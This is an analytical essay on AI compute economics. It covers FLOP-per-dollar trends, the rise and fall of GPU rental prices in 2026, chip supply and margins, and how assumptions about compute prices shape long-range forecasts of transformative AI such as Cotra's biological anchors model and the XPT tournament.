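Some researchers want to replace the single trend in FLOP per dollar with a separate forecast for each type of chip, because each type has its own bottleneck. For example, better packaging could greatly increase the supply of wafer-sized chips but do little for a GPU that sits idle half the time because of its software. A trend fitted to GPUs also would not predict a breakthrough in another design.

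The usual measures also stop being comparable. Groq's LPU has no external memory, so its external memory bandwidth, which analysts track for GPUs, is zero. FuriosaAI's chips work on larger blocks of data than ordinary matrix multiplication does, and may do more useful work for each byte they move. The combined FLOP/s of these chips doesn't measure how many tokens they can generate.

However, separate forecasts need far more data, and the newest designs have almost no history. A forecaster would have to guess when each bottleneck will ease and each design's future market share. For training, the extra guesses are hard to justify. Developers train nearly all large models on GPUs and similar chips such as Google's TPUs, and training performs enough operations per byte to keep those chips busy.

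The evidence from training is reasonably good. Meta's utilisation of 38–43% when training Llama 3.1 405B is within the usual 30–50%, so a forecaster who assumes 40% will rarely be wrong by much more than a third, compared with a factor of ten for agents. Nvidia projects that training on Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs, which is close to what Rubin's 3.5-fold lead over the GB200 in 4-bit speed would suggest, though both figures are Nvidia's.

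Operations per second are also becoming a less reliable way to compare chips for training, because reinforcement learning involves inference when the model generates the answers it learns from. The larger the share of a training run spent generating answers, the more its cost depends on bandwidth and memory. Separate tracking is already worthwhile for inference, and may become so for training if reinforcement learning keeps growing or developers move to very different chips.

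### Which forecasts are exposed

Forecasts of when a developer could afford a training run of a given size are the least exposed to this problem. They depend on the price of training FLOP, which GPUs and TPUs will mostly determine over the next few years.

Forecasts that count running AI workers are much more exposed. They divide the world's computing capacity by the amount one worker needs, so the count depends heavily on what the workers do. If each worker needs 35 tokens a second, Epoch AI's estimate for the Blackwell chips of 2025 implies that they could run about 570 million workers with 8,000-token prompts, or 14 million with 128,000-token prompts. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a separate Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

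Capacity grows tenfold in 2.4 years at 2.6× a year, and in 1.5 years at 4.6×. Forecasts of the number of agents based on FLOP alone will probably be too low while new chips are replacing old ones. But extending the 4.6× rate for a decade would assume that the gains from one unusually good change of generation will continue. A safer method is to start from measured tokens per dollar, at a stated prompt length and speed, and add new generations only as benchmarks for them appear.

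## Why the price a developer pays can rise while chips improve

Most of the price trends described so far track the purchase price of chips. Many developers rent their chips, however, and rents rose in 2026 while chips kept improving. A one-year contract for an H100 cost 38% more in March 2026 than in October 2025, although the chip was no faster.

A chip's production cost is what the manufacturer spends on silicon, memory and packaging. The purchase price adds the seller's margin. The rental price is what a user pays to use the chip for an hour, and over time it has to cover the purchase, the building and the electricity. Better designs and factories lower the production cost of each operation, but the purchase and rental prices also depend on demand for the chips.

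### What a FLOP costs an owner

The owner of a chip can work out the cost of a FLOP from a year's costs and a year's work:

cost per FLOP = (yearly capital cost + yearly power and hosting) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × hours in use × 3,600)

The yearly capital cost is the purchase cost divided by the number of years the chip stays in use. Epoch AI puts the 2023 price of an H100 at $30,000. This example assumes that the chip's share of the server and network costs another $15,000, and that power and hosting cost $3,000 a year. If the chip runs for 8,000 hours a year at 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.1×10^22 16-bit operations a year.

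| Chip life | Capital cost a year | Total cost a year | Cost per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $15,000 | $18,000 | $2.25 | 6.3×10^17 |
| 6 years | $7,500 | $10,500 | $1.31 | 1.1×10^18 |

Doubling the chip's life raises FLOP per dollar by 71%, about as much as a year and a half of growth at the 41% annual rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. FLOP per dollar doesn't double because the yearly bill for power and hosting stays the same. If the owner also pays 10% interest, the hourly cost rises to $2.64 for the shorter life and $1.67 for the longer one.

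The choice between three years and six was controversial in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers expected rents for older chips to fall steeply as Blackwell arrived, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, the owner in this example would lose money over a three-year life and barely break even over six years.

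Rents then rose, and the six-year assumption looked much more plausible. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts, in some cases through 2028, at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. The price of compute had stayed fixed for those customers, as Lohn and Musser assumed, although much better chips had come onto the market.

An owner has reason to keep an old chip running as long as its rent covers power and hosting, which cost about $0.38 an hour in this example. Old chips therefore stay in use longer when a shortage raises rents, and are retired sooner when a glut lowers them. A forecaster who assumes a fixed chip life is also guessing at future rents.

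### Rents in 2026

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 1.43×10^18 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) an hour. At a rental price of $1.70 an hour, a dollar buys about 8.4×10^17 FLOP. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, it buys 6.1×10^17, or 28% less. The price rise cancelled about 11 months of improvement in FLOP per dollar at 41% a year.

H100 rental prices seem to have kept rising after March. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour, from an index of completed rentals. At that price, a dollar buys 5.2×10^17 FLOP. The March figure comes from a different index, published by SemiAnalysis, so some of the difference may be due to method.

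Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, as reported in 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The last column below assumes 40% utilisation and a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations a second for the two Blackwell chips.

| Chip | Price an hour before | From 1 October | Increase | 16-bit FLOP per dollar at the new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
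| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% | 3.2×10^17 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% | 2.6×10^17 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% | 3.8×10^17 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% | 3.4×10^17 |

At these prices, a customer who trains with 16-bit numbers gets only 8% more operations per dollar from a B300 than from an H100. The H200 is worse value than the H100 because it performs the same number of operations and the extra rent pays for memory. A customer who can replace 8-bit numbers with 4-bit ones gets over three times as many operations per dollar from the B300 as from the H100. Rents for new chips reflect their inference performance, and SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still be the best value for training.

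Rents for the new B200 chip also rose faster than those for the older H100 and A100. The B200's spot rent, the price for immediate use without a long contract, rose 28% from May to November, according to data from the firm Silicon Data reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. B200 rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month ones.

Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SpaceX, which develops Grok and also rents out chips, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53.

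Prices were very high before these falls. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, still more than Nebius's new October price. The B200's price rose to $9.52 in the same week.

### Why the price indices disagree

In mid-October, renting an H100 for an hour cost $2.74 according to the transaction index. The median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, and Nebius charged $4.50. EconoTimes warns against comparing the index directly with the median, because they use different data and dates. The index also gives more weight to larger rentals, and large customers usually pay less per chip.

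Advertised prices are mostly for on-demand rental, which requires no long commitment. Most of the market consists of contracts for six months or more at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis estimates these prices by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checking their answers against actual deals, including some it arranges itself. Cloud companies change their on-demand prices only occasionally, so when demand rises, their chips sell out before the advertised price rises.

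A forecaster can't correct for this by taking a fixed discount off advertised prices. H100 transaction prices in October were well below the advertised median, but the $6.53 market rate for an H200 in late November was above the $5.40 that Nebius advertised.

Contract length makes an even larger difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the yearly revenue that data-centre companies earn per megawatt. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt, so the revenue figures can be converted into a rough hourly price per chip.

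| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt a year | Approximate price per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months (CoreWeave) | $40 million | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimated by HSBC) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| 3 years (IREN) | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| 5 years (IREN and Nscale) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |
| Build cost spread over 5 years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.05–2.70 |

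The contracts cover different chips and don't all measure megawatts the same way, so the hourly prices are only approximate. Even so, customers on the shortest contracts paid two to four times as much per hour as those on five-year ones. The cheapest five-year contract barely covered the cost of building.

AI developers sign most of the four- and five-year contracts, so a change in the spot price affects them slowly. But Anthropic and Google also rent from SpaceX on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, so they are not fully protected.

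Prices also vary with cluster size. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said rents were falling for clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected ones. SpaceX has an interest in high rents for large clusters, but the claim is plausible because large training runs need fast links between chips. If he is right, the cost of renting a cluster for a frontier training run could have risen in November while most indices fell.

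### Demand, memory and margins

Demand for AI can grow much faster than the supply of chips, because new factories and data centres take years to build. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about 10× a year. At those rates, supply would keep up only if developers cut the computation per token almost threefold every year.

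Whether there was already a shortage depended on how many tokens people used and how long their prompts were. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as many tokens as engineers at Meta and Apple. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply five times the highest estimate with 8,000-token prompts, but only an eighth of that estimate with 128,000-token prompts.

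These estimates are rough because Epoch AI didn't know the size of the models that produced the tokens, and a growing share of the tokens may come from small, cheap models. But the rental market showed the same shortage. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

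Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types of memory were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Epoch AI's purchase-price series leaves out most of these increases because it doesn't cover the rest of the server.

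Rent increases can also lead to further increases for a while, because cloud companies hurry to buy more servers when rents rise, which raises server prices and gives the companies a reason to charge more.

Epoch AI expected the shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices instead fell while rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Use of AI surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply. With token prices falling, developers can keep paying higher rents only if they need far less computation for each token or keep finding new investors.

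New supply also helps explain the November fall. For most of 2026, cloud companies had committed nearly all their new chips to five-year contracts, leaving little for anyone else. 凤凰网 lists over 600 megawatts that Nvidia's partners are bringing online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and about 300 megawatts that became available when new US export rules cut off foreign customers. At 480 GB300s per megawatt, that would be more than 400,000 chips. SpaceX is also building 3,000 megawatts and plans to rent out part of it on short contracts.

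The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". One month of falling rental prices is too little evidence of a lasting glut, especially since SpaceX was looking to rent GB300s so that it could keep its Colossus 2 data centre for training. But the fall is enough to show that forecasters shouldn't assume the price rise of early 2026 will continue.

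### In-house chips and Nvidia's margin

Google and Amazon can avoid part of the purchase price of chips by designing their own. Epoch AI's figures overstate the price-performance of these chips relative to Nvidia's, because they include Nvidia's margin but leave out whatever Google and Amazon add when they rent their chips to customers.

On those figures, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 1.9 times. But if Google sold the v6e at a gross margin of 60%, keeping 60% of the price after paying its suppliers, an outside buyer would get about the same performance per dollar as from a GB300. A 47% margin would remove Trainium2's advantage in the same way.

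The procurement figure suits a forecast of what Google can train on its own TPUs, but is too optimistic for a customer who rents them. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers. When Epoch AI adds those sales at market prices, the TPU's performance per dollar may appear to fall even though the chip hasn't changed.

A developer that switches from buying chips to using its own can get much more compute per dollar without any progress in hardware. Avoiding a 60% margin would give it 2.5 times as much compute per dollar, equal to about 2.7 years of growth at 41% a year. Like a cut in Nvidia's margin, this gain can happen only once.

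### When extra spending buys fewer chips

Forecasts usually treat spending and the price of compute as separate inputs. Events in 2026 suggest that they move together, because AI's success raises demand for chips.

Suppose spending across the whole industry doubles. If manufacturers can supply any quantity at the same price, customers get twice as much compute. If supply can't grow at all that year, the price doubles and customers get no more compute than before. If each 1% rise in price leads manufacturers to supply 1% more compute, price and quantity both rise by about 41%. A small developer can double its budget without affecting the price, but the largest developers and cloud companies can't if they all do it at once.

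If AI revenue disappoints and investors spend less, rents will fall and each remaining dollar will buy more compute. A forecaster who cuts the spending estimate but leaves the price alone will underestimate how much compute developers can buy. Because spending and price move together, a simulation that draws them independently will produce too many extreme outcomes, such as very high spending in a year when chips are very cheap.

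For a forecast based on spending, a single jump in rental prices matters much less than a change in the price trend. If a developer's compute would otherwise grow 5× a year, a lasting 38% price rise delays that growth by less than three months. The delay gets longer only if prices keep rising relative to the trend. Past trends already include some scarcity, because GPUs were also scarce in 2023 and 2024, so adding a penalty for every shortage would count part of the effect twice.

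### Counting chips instead of dollars

A forecaster can avoid the price altogether by starting from the supply of silicon:

training compute = performance per area × area of AI chips made in a year × share used for the run × training time × utilisation

Performance per area is the FLOP/s a chip gets from each square millimetre of silicon. The H100 gets about 1.2 trillion 16-bit operations a second from each square millimetre. Nvidia's Rubin, which has two dies, each about the size of the H100's, gets roughly twice as much. Performance per area therefore grew about 19% a year over four years, much more slowly than speed per chip, because much of the extra speed comes from using more silicon.

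For chip output, Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June 2026 that manufacturers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. That is growth of 61% and then 43%. If the average chip has the same area in both years, the forecast for 2027 is:

1.19 (performance per area) × 1.43 (chip output) = 1.70× as much computing power

To grow 5× that year, the largest training run would need to nearly triple its share of the world's new chips, run for longer, or do some of both. The 1.70× figure is probably too low, because chips have been getting larger and using fewer bits per number. Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5× a year includes such changes. With that figure, the share would still have to double.

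This method makes the limits of a trend easier to see. No training run can use more chips than exist, and AI can take factory capacity from phones and other products only until it has most of that capacity. The calculation also doesn't depend on inflation, interest rates, Nvidia's margin, or whether an H100 costs $2.74 or $4.50 an hour.

Manufacturers build factories when they expect customers to buy the chips, so a fall in AI spending would reduce chip output after a few years. It would probably also reduce research on new designs, slowing the growth in performance per unit of chip area.

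The inputs are also hard to measure. Analysts publish chip counts more often than silicon area, so a small TPU counts the same as a large Blackwell GPU. Few developers disclose how they divide their chips between training, experiments and customers, which makes it hard to estimate the share used for one training run. Silicon may not be the limit either, because a shortage of memory, packaging or electricity can restrict computing power even when processor dies are plentiful.

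Factories already planned will largely determine chip supply for the next two or three years, so counting chips is a useful way to check a forecast in dollars over that period. Suppose a forecaster expects the industry's spending on chips to double in 2027. If output rises only 43%, as JPMorgan expects, spending per chip has to rise by 40%. The forecaster then has to decide how much of that 40% will pay for faster chips and how much will go to higher margins.

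## What the assumption does to forecasts decades ahead

A forecaster can check a forecast for the next two or three years against planned chip factories, but a forecast for 2050 has to assume a long-run trend in the price of compute. If spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, assuming a constant price lengthens the forecast wait by about a sixth. If both stall, the forecast depends almost entirely on the price trend.

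### The arrival formula

Effective compute grows through higher spending, cheaper compute and better algorithms, so:

years to wait = doublings of effective compute still needed ÷ (yearly doublings from spending + price-performance + algorithms)

Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses an Epoch AI figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress. These rates equal 1.81, 0.58 and 1.58 doublings a year, or 3.97 in total. Reaching a million times today's effective compute takes about 20 doublings, or 5.0 years at this rate. If a forecast assumes constant cost per unit of compute, the total falls to 3.39 doublings a year and the wait rises to 5.9 years.

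Holding the price constant lengthens the wait by the yearly doublings from price-performance divided by the yearly doublings from spending and algorithms combined. Here that is 0.58 ÷ 3.39, or 17%, however many doublings the forecast requires. The percentage grows as spending and algorithms contribute less. The table uses the same 20 doublings and assumes the economy grows 3% a year.

| Spending | Algorithms | Wait if price-performance grows 1.49× a year | Wait if price is fixed | Effect of fixing the price |
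|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× a year | 3× a year | 5.0 years | 5.9 years | 17% longer |
| 3.5× a year | No gains | 8.4 years | 11.1 years | 32% longer |
| Grows with the economy | 3× a year | 9.1 years | 12.3 years | 35% longer |
| Grows with the economy | No gains | 32 years | 469 years | 14 times as long |

In the last row, a forecaster who fixes the price is left with economic growth alone, and the date recedes almost without limit.

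How much the disagreement among studies of chip prices matters also depends on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve. The studies' estimates run from 26% to 69% a year. Going from the lowest to the highest changes the wait by about half a year if spending and algorithms continue to advance at current rates, but by 28 years if spending only keeps pace with the economy and algorithms stop improving.

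The formula assumes constant rates, but spending can't keep growing at a constant rate for decades. At 3.5× a year, the largest training run would soon cost more than the economy's entire output. Long-range models therefore let spending grow quickly until it reaches some share of GDP, then slow its growth. After that, the forecast depends much more on the price of compute.

### Cotra's biological anchors model

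Cotra's 2020 model was the most influential of these long-range forecasts. She first estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, in six ways. One estimate used the computation a human brain performs during childhood, and another used all the computation that evolution performed in producing humans. Three assumed a neural network about as computationally demanding as the brain, and differed in the length of the task the network must complete for each training example. The last took the number of parameters from the size of the human genome. Her weighted combination of the six ranged from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

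For each later year, Cotra estimated the largest training run that anyone could afford and compared it with the requirement, which better algorithms steadily reduced. The probability for that year was the share of her distribution that had become affordable. The model therefore estimates when someone could pay for the training run, and building the system would take longer.

She assumed that a dollar would buy 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that progress would level off at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. She also assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that spending would then double about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. In her model, the chance that the required compute would be affordable by 2050 was 46%, and the median year was about 2052.

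Those inputs imply the following for the median year:

1. From 2025 to 2052, the price halves 10.8 times, so a dollar buys 7×10^20 FLOP.
2. Spending reaches its ceiling around 2047. By 2052, 1% of US GDP is about $580 billion, if GDP grows 3% a year from 2021.
3. The largest affordable run is therefore about 4.2×10^32 FLOP.

That is a million times as large as the run she expected in 2025, or 20 doublings. Cheaper compute accounts for 10.8 of those doublings and higher spending for the other 9.2. After 2047, nearly all the growth in physical compute comes from falling prices.

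This gives some support to an objection from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, would continue. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that continued hardware progress was only one of many background assumptions. But hardware progress supplied more than half of the growth in physical compute, so it was more important than that reply suggests.

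Cotra called her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the estimates in her report. She thought they were most reliable up to about 2040, but her median date was 12 years later.

The ceiling also looks too high. At the energy limit Ho and colleagues estimated for today's transistors, even free hardware could deliver only about 10^22 FLOP per dollar, roughly a hundredth of the ceiling. At Cotra's rate of improvement, FLOP per dollar would reach that limit around 2061. This doesn't affect her median date, but it makes the later part of her distribution less plausible unless a new kind of hardware arrives or electricity becomes far cheaper.

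### The 2025 price against the market

In 2022, Cotra decided that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out her reasons. Cotra had used the V100, but the A100 offered two to three times as much compute per dollar. Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed. Utilisation had also risen from about a third to a half. Taking the middle of each range gives:

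2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4

This raised her figure for 2025 from 4×10^17 to 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar, but she left the halving time at 2.5 years. Her median forecast for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040, mostly for other reasons, such as a lower bar for what counts as transformative.

Cotra's original 2020 figure turned out to be closer than her revised one. An H100 rented at the October 2025 price delivered about 8.4×10^17 16-bit FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation, and the figure for Grok 4 is about 1.0×10^18. These are 2.1 and 2.5 times the 2020 figure, while the revised figure is about four times too high. Counting 8-bit operations would double the H100's figure, but it would still be less than half the revised one.

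The revision's starting figure for compute per dollar is probably too high. It implies that a dollar bought nearly 10^18 FLOP in 2020, about what it bought Grok 4's developer five years later, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-3 imply only about 1.6×10^17. A discount that large customers could get on an old chip when demand was low is also weak evidence of what they would pay during a shortage.

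Cotra's original inputs were even more accurate in combination. A $1 billion training run at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar would use 4×10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP and cost about half as much. The errors nearly cancelled because she overestimated both the cost of the run and the price of compute by a factor of about two.

### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Three of the questions covered the price of compute, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of algorithms, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar converted their answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

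| Input | Cotra | XPT median | XPT range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4×10^17 (2020), 3.8×10^18 (2022) | 7×10^17 | 3.6×10^17 to 1.5×10^18 |
| Halving time of the price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
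| Halving time of compute requirements | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

Cotra's starting values are for 2025, and the tournament's are for 2024. The ranges run from the group's median answer for the 5th percentile to its median answer for the 95th, so they are roughly 90% intervals.

With the median XPT inputs, the probability in Cotra's model that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved to about 2090. The most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and the most conservative gave a date after 2100. These dates come from changing all the inputs together, so they don't isolate the effect of the compute price. The superforecasters themselves, when asked directly, gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared with about 35% from the model with their inputs.

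The tournament's price question differed from Cotra's. It asked for the lowest price of computing speed on a widely used processor, so forecasters had no reason to include gains specific to AI, such as lower precision. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used an outdated source and predicted future prices higher than those already available.

To forecast spending, many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while Cotra worked backwards from what a large company could afford. Her method came much closer to actual spending. Grok 4 cost about 14 times the tournament's median forecast for 2024 and seven times the top of its forecast range.

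### Changing only the price

Cotra's inputs make a run of 4.2×10^32 FLOP affordable in 2052, her median year. To isolate the effect of price, one can calculate when other inputs would make a run of that size affordable. This shortcut leaves out differences in algorithmic progress, which levels off in her model.

The shortcut reproduces Hadshar's results well. With all the median XPT inputs, it reaches 4.2×10^32 FLOP in 2091, compared with about 2090 in the full model. With the most aggressive inputs, it reaches that level in 2066, compared with about 2065, and with the most conservative, in 2145, compared with after 2100. Each row of the table changes one of Cotra's 2020 inputs and keeps the rest.

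| What changes | Date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2052 | – |
| Starting price: 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar (Cotra in 2022) | 2046 | 6 years earlier |
| Price halves every 1.7 years | 2045 | 7 years earlier |
| Price halves every 2.6 years | 2053 | 1 year later |
| Price halves every 4.1 years | 2067 | 15 years later |
| Price halves every 7.5 years | 2093 | 41 years later |
| Price never falls | After 2300 | Over 250 years later |
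| Spending: $35 million at the start, doubling every 8.4 years | 2073 | 21 years later |

The median XPT halving time for the price of compute delays the date by 15 years, and the XPT spending inputs delay it by 21. Hadshar also names spending as the biggest cause of the difference, followed by the halving time. If the XPT starting price and halving time both replace Cotra's, the delay shrinks slightly and the date is 2064.

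Errors in the starting price of compute matter much less than errors in how fast that price falls. Cotra's revision changed the starting price more than ninefold but moved the forecasted date by only six years. The effect of a longer halving time is small at first but grows every year. By 2052, a price that halves every 4.1 years is 19 times as high as one that halves every 2.5 years.

The fixed-price assumption makes the model useless for forecasts decades ahead. Once spending reaches 1% of GDP, the largest run could grow only 3% a year and would not reach the same compute until some time in the 2300s. A forecaster could justify such a date only by arguing that hardware progress will stop permanently.

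### Was a halving every 2.5 years too optimistic?

Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra overestimated how fast compute prices would fall. Barnett also objected that she used single numbers for price, spending and algorithms, so her final distribution left out her uncertainty about them. That distribution's spread of 20-odd powers of ten came entirely from the compute requirement.

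Barnett expected the price of compute to halve every three to four years, or more slowly. He cited an estimate that it had halved every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and a similar slowdown in the growth of supercomputer performance. Cotra had also seen the slower recent trend, but she expected prices to fall faster because the older trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, and because the new A100 was a large improvement on the V100. Barnett found both reasons weak. He thought there was an 80% chance that the hardware milestones in her report were too optimistic.

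A halving time of three to four years would move the date from 2052 to between 2057 and 2066. Cotra's report already included a conservative case that combined a 3.5-year halving time with other cautious assumptions and had a median close to 2100.

So far, the data fit Cotra's forecast better than Barnett's. She assumes FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which is growth of 32% a year, while Barnett's three to four years means 19–26%. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 41% a year for Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007, and the gain since the A100 has been about 30%. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Even 2.3 years is shorter than the shortest cost-halving time in the XPT range.

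One reader had suggested an explanation in a reply to Barnett. The price that matters is the price of compute for large AI training runs, which could fall faster than the general price of computing because of specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic. The reader expected this faster decline to last perhaps ten years.

Given that caveat, Barnett's objection could still be right. He was arguing about a trend that had to last 50 years, and the evidence covers only the first few. Much of the recent gain came from sources that designers can't use again. A halving time of 2.5 years until the early 2030s and four years after that would fit both the record and his argument.

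In the same discussion, a commenter from the chip industry pointed to the rising cost of factories. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, and that cost doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. At those rates, one factory would cost as much as world GDP by about 2080. If past progress depended on the extra spending, and factory spending could grow only as fast as the economy from then on, the doubling time for FLOP per dollar would rise from 3.5 years to about 20. Another reader replied that newer factories also produce much more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. This weakens the argument about price, but someone still has to raise the money for each factory.

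Barnett's objection to single numbers holds up better, as the XPT range shows. A halving time of 4.1 years gives 2067. The fast end of the range brings that date forward by 14 years, and the slow end pushes it back by 26. The delay is larger because the wait is inversely proportional to the rate at which the price falls, so lowering the rate lengthens the wait more than raising it by the same amount shortens it. A single number leaves out both tails, and so most of what a reader needs to know about the price.

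Barnett concluded that accounting for this uncertainty would make the forecast wider and later. A commenter noticed that it would also raise the chance of an early date, including one before 2030. Cotra's model gave about 8% for 2030. The early tail turned out to matter more than the late one. Hobbhahn also criticised the use of single values and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

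### Sampling the price

Barnett later co-wrote the framework behind the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model, which draws most of its inputs from distributions. The Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement from a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's prediction errors to its size and training data. It sets the requirement at the amount of compute where a judge would have to read a very long text to tell the language model's writing from a human expert's.

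The model builds up FLOP per dollar in several steps:

1. It starts from a projection of GPU speed by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu.
2. It multiplies that speed by a gain from specialisation. The yearly rate varies from one simulation to the next, with a median of about 26% and an 80% interval of roughly 10% to 78%.
3. It caps the total gain from specialisation at 250×, because designers can exhaust that kind of improvement.
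4. It multiplies the resulting speed by the lifetime of a GPU, and divides by a fixed price of $5,000.

At the median rate, the gain from specialisation would reach its cap of 250× after about 24 years. The published equation takes the larger of the projected gain and 250×, which must be a slip, since the text describes 250× as a cap.

The lifetime depends on how fast hardware improves:

lifetime in years = 1.2 ÷ (yearly growth in speed + 0.1)

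In the model, a GPU lasts three years if speed grows 30% a year, but 12 if progress stops, because there is nothing better to replace it with. A halt after growth of 30% a year cuts the cost of compute to a quarter, and a halt after faster growth cuts it further. The model overstates these savings, because owners keep paying for power and hosting, and old chips eventually fail.

The $5,000 price matched the FLOP per dollar of large training runs in 2023, but holding it fixed is also a problem because all later growth in speed then counts as growth in speed per dollar. Real prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose about 15% a year between 2007 and 2025. The model leaves out this trend, which is similar in size to the pace of specialisation that it samples carefully.

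The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Its median was 2029, with 10% of simulations before 2025 and 10% after 2084. Hardware price can explain only a little of the uncertainty near the median. By 2029, the 80% interval for specialisation covers gains from 1.9× to 57×, a difference of nearly five doublings, which would take about 15 months at the current pace of 3.97 doublings a year. The late tail probably comes more from the compute requirement and the limits on spending and algorithms than from hardware price.

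### Where price ranks

The compute requirement is the largest source of uncertainty about the date. Cotra's estimates of it differ by up to 26 powers of ten. At current rates, each additional power of ten delays the date by ten months. In her model, once spending reaches its ceiling and algorithms level off, each delays it by seven and a half years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the median, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Despite this uncertainty, the requirement wasn't the main reason her date now looks too late.

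The relative importance of the inputs that grow depends on whether the current boom continues. If the others keep growing at today's rates, freezing spending lengthens the wait by 84%, freezing algorithms by 67% and freezing the price of compute by 17%. In Cotra's model, however, spending reaches a ceiling and algorithms level off, and a plausible change in the price's halving time can move the forecast date by 15 years, nearly as much as the XPT spending inputs do.

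A ranking of inputs can mislead if each input is varied only within the range that forecasters thought likely, and algorithmic progress is an example. Hadshar lengthened the tournament's halving time for compute requirements from 1.6 to 2.72 years and found that the results hardly changed. But a 3× yearly improvement in algorithms means a halving time of about 0.63 years, far shorter than any that Cotra or the superforecasters tried.

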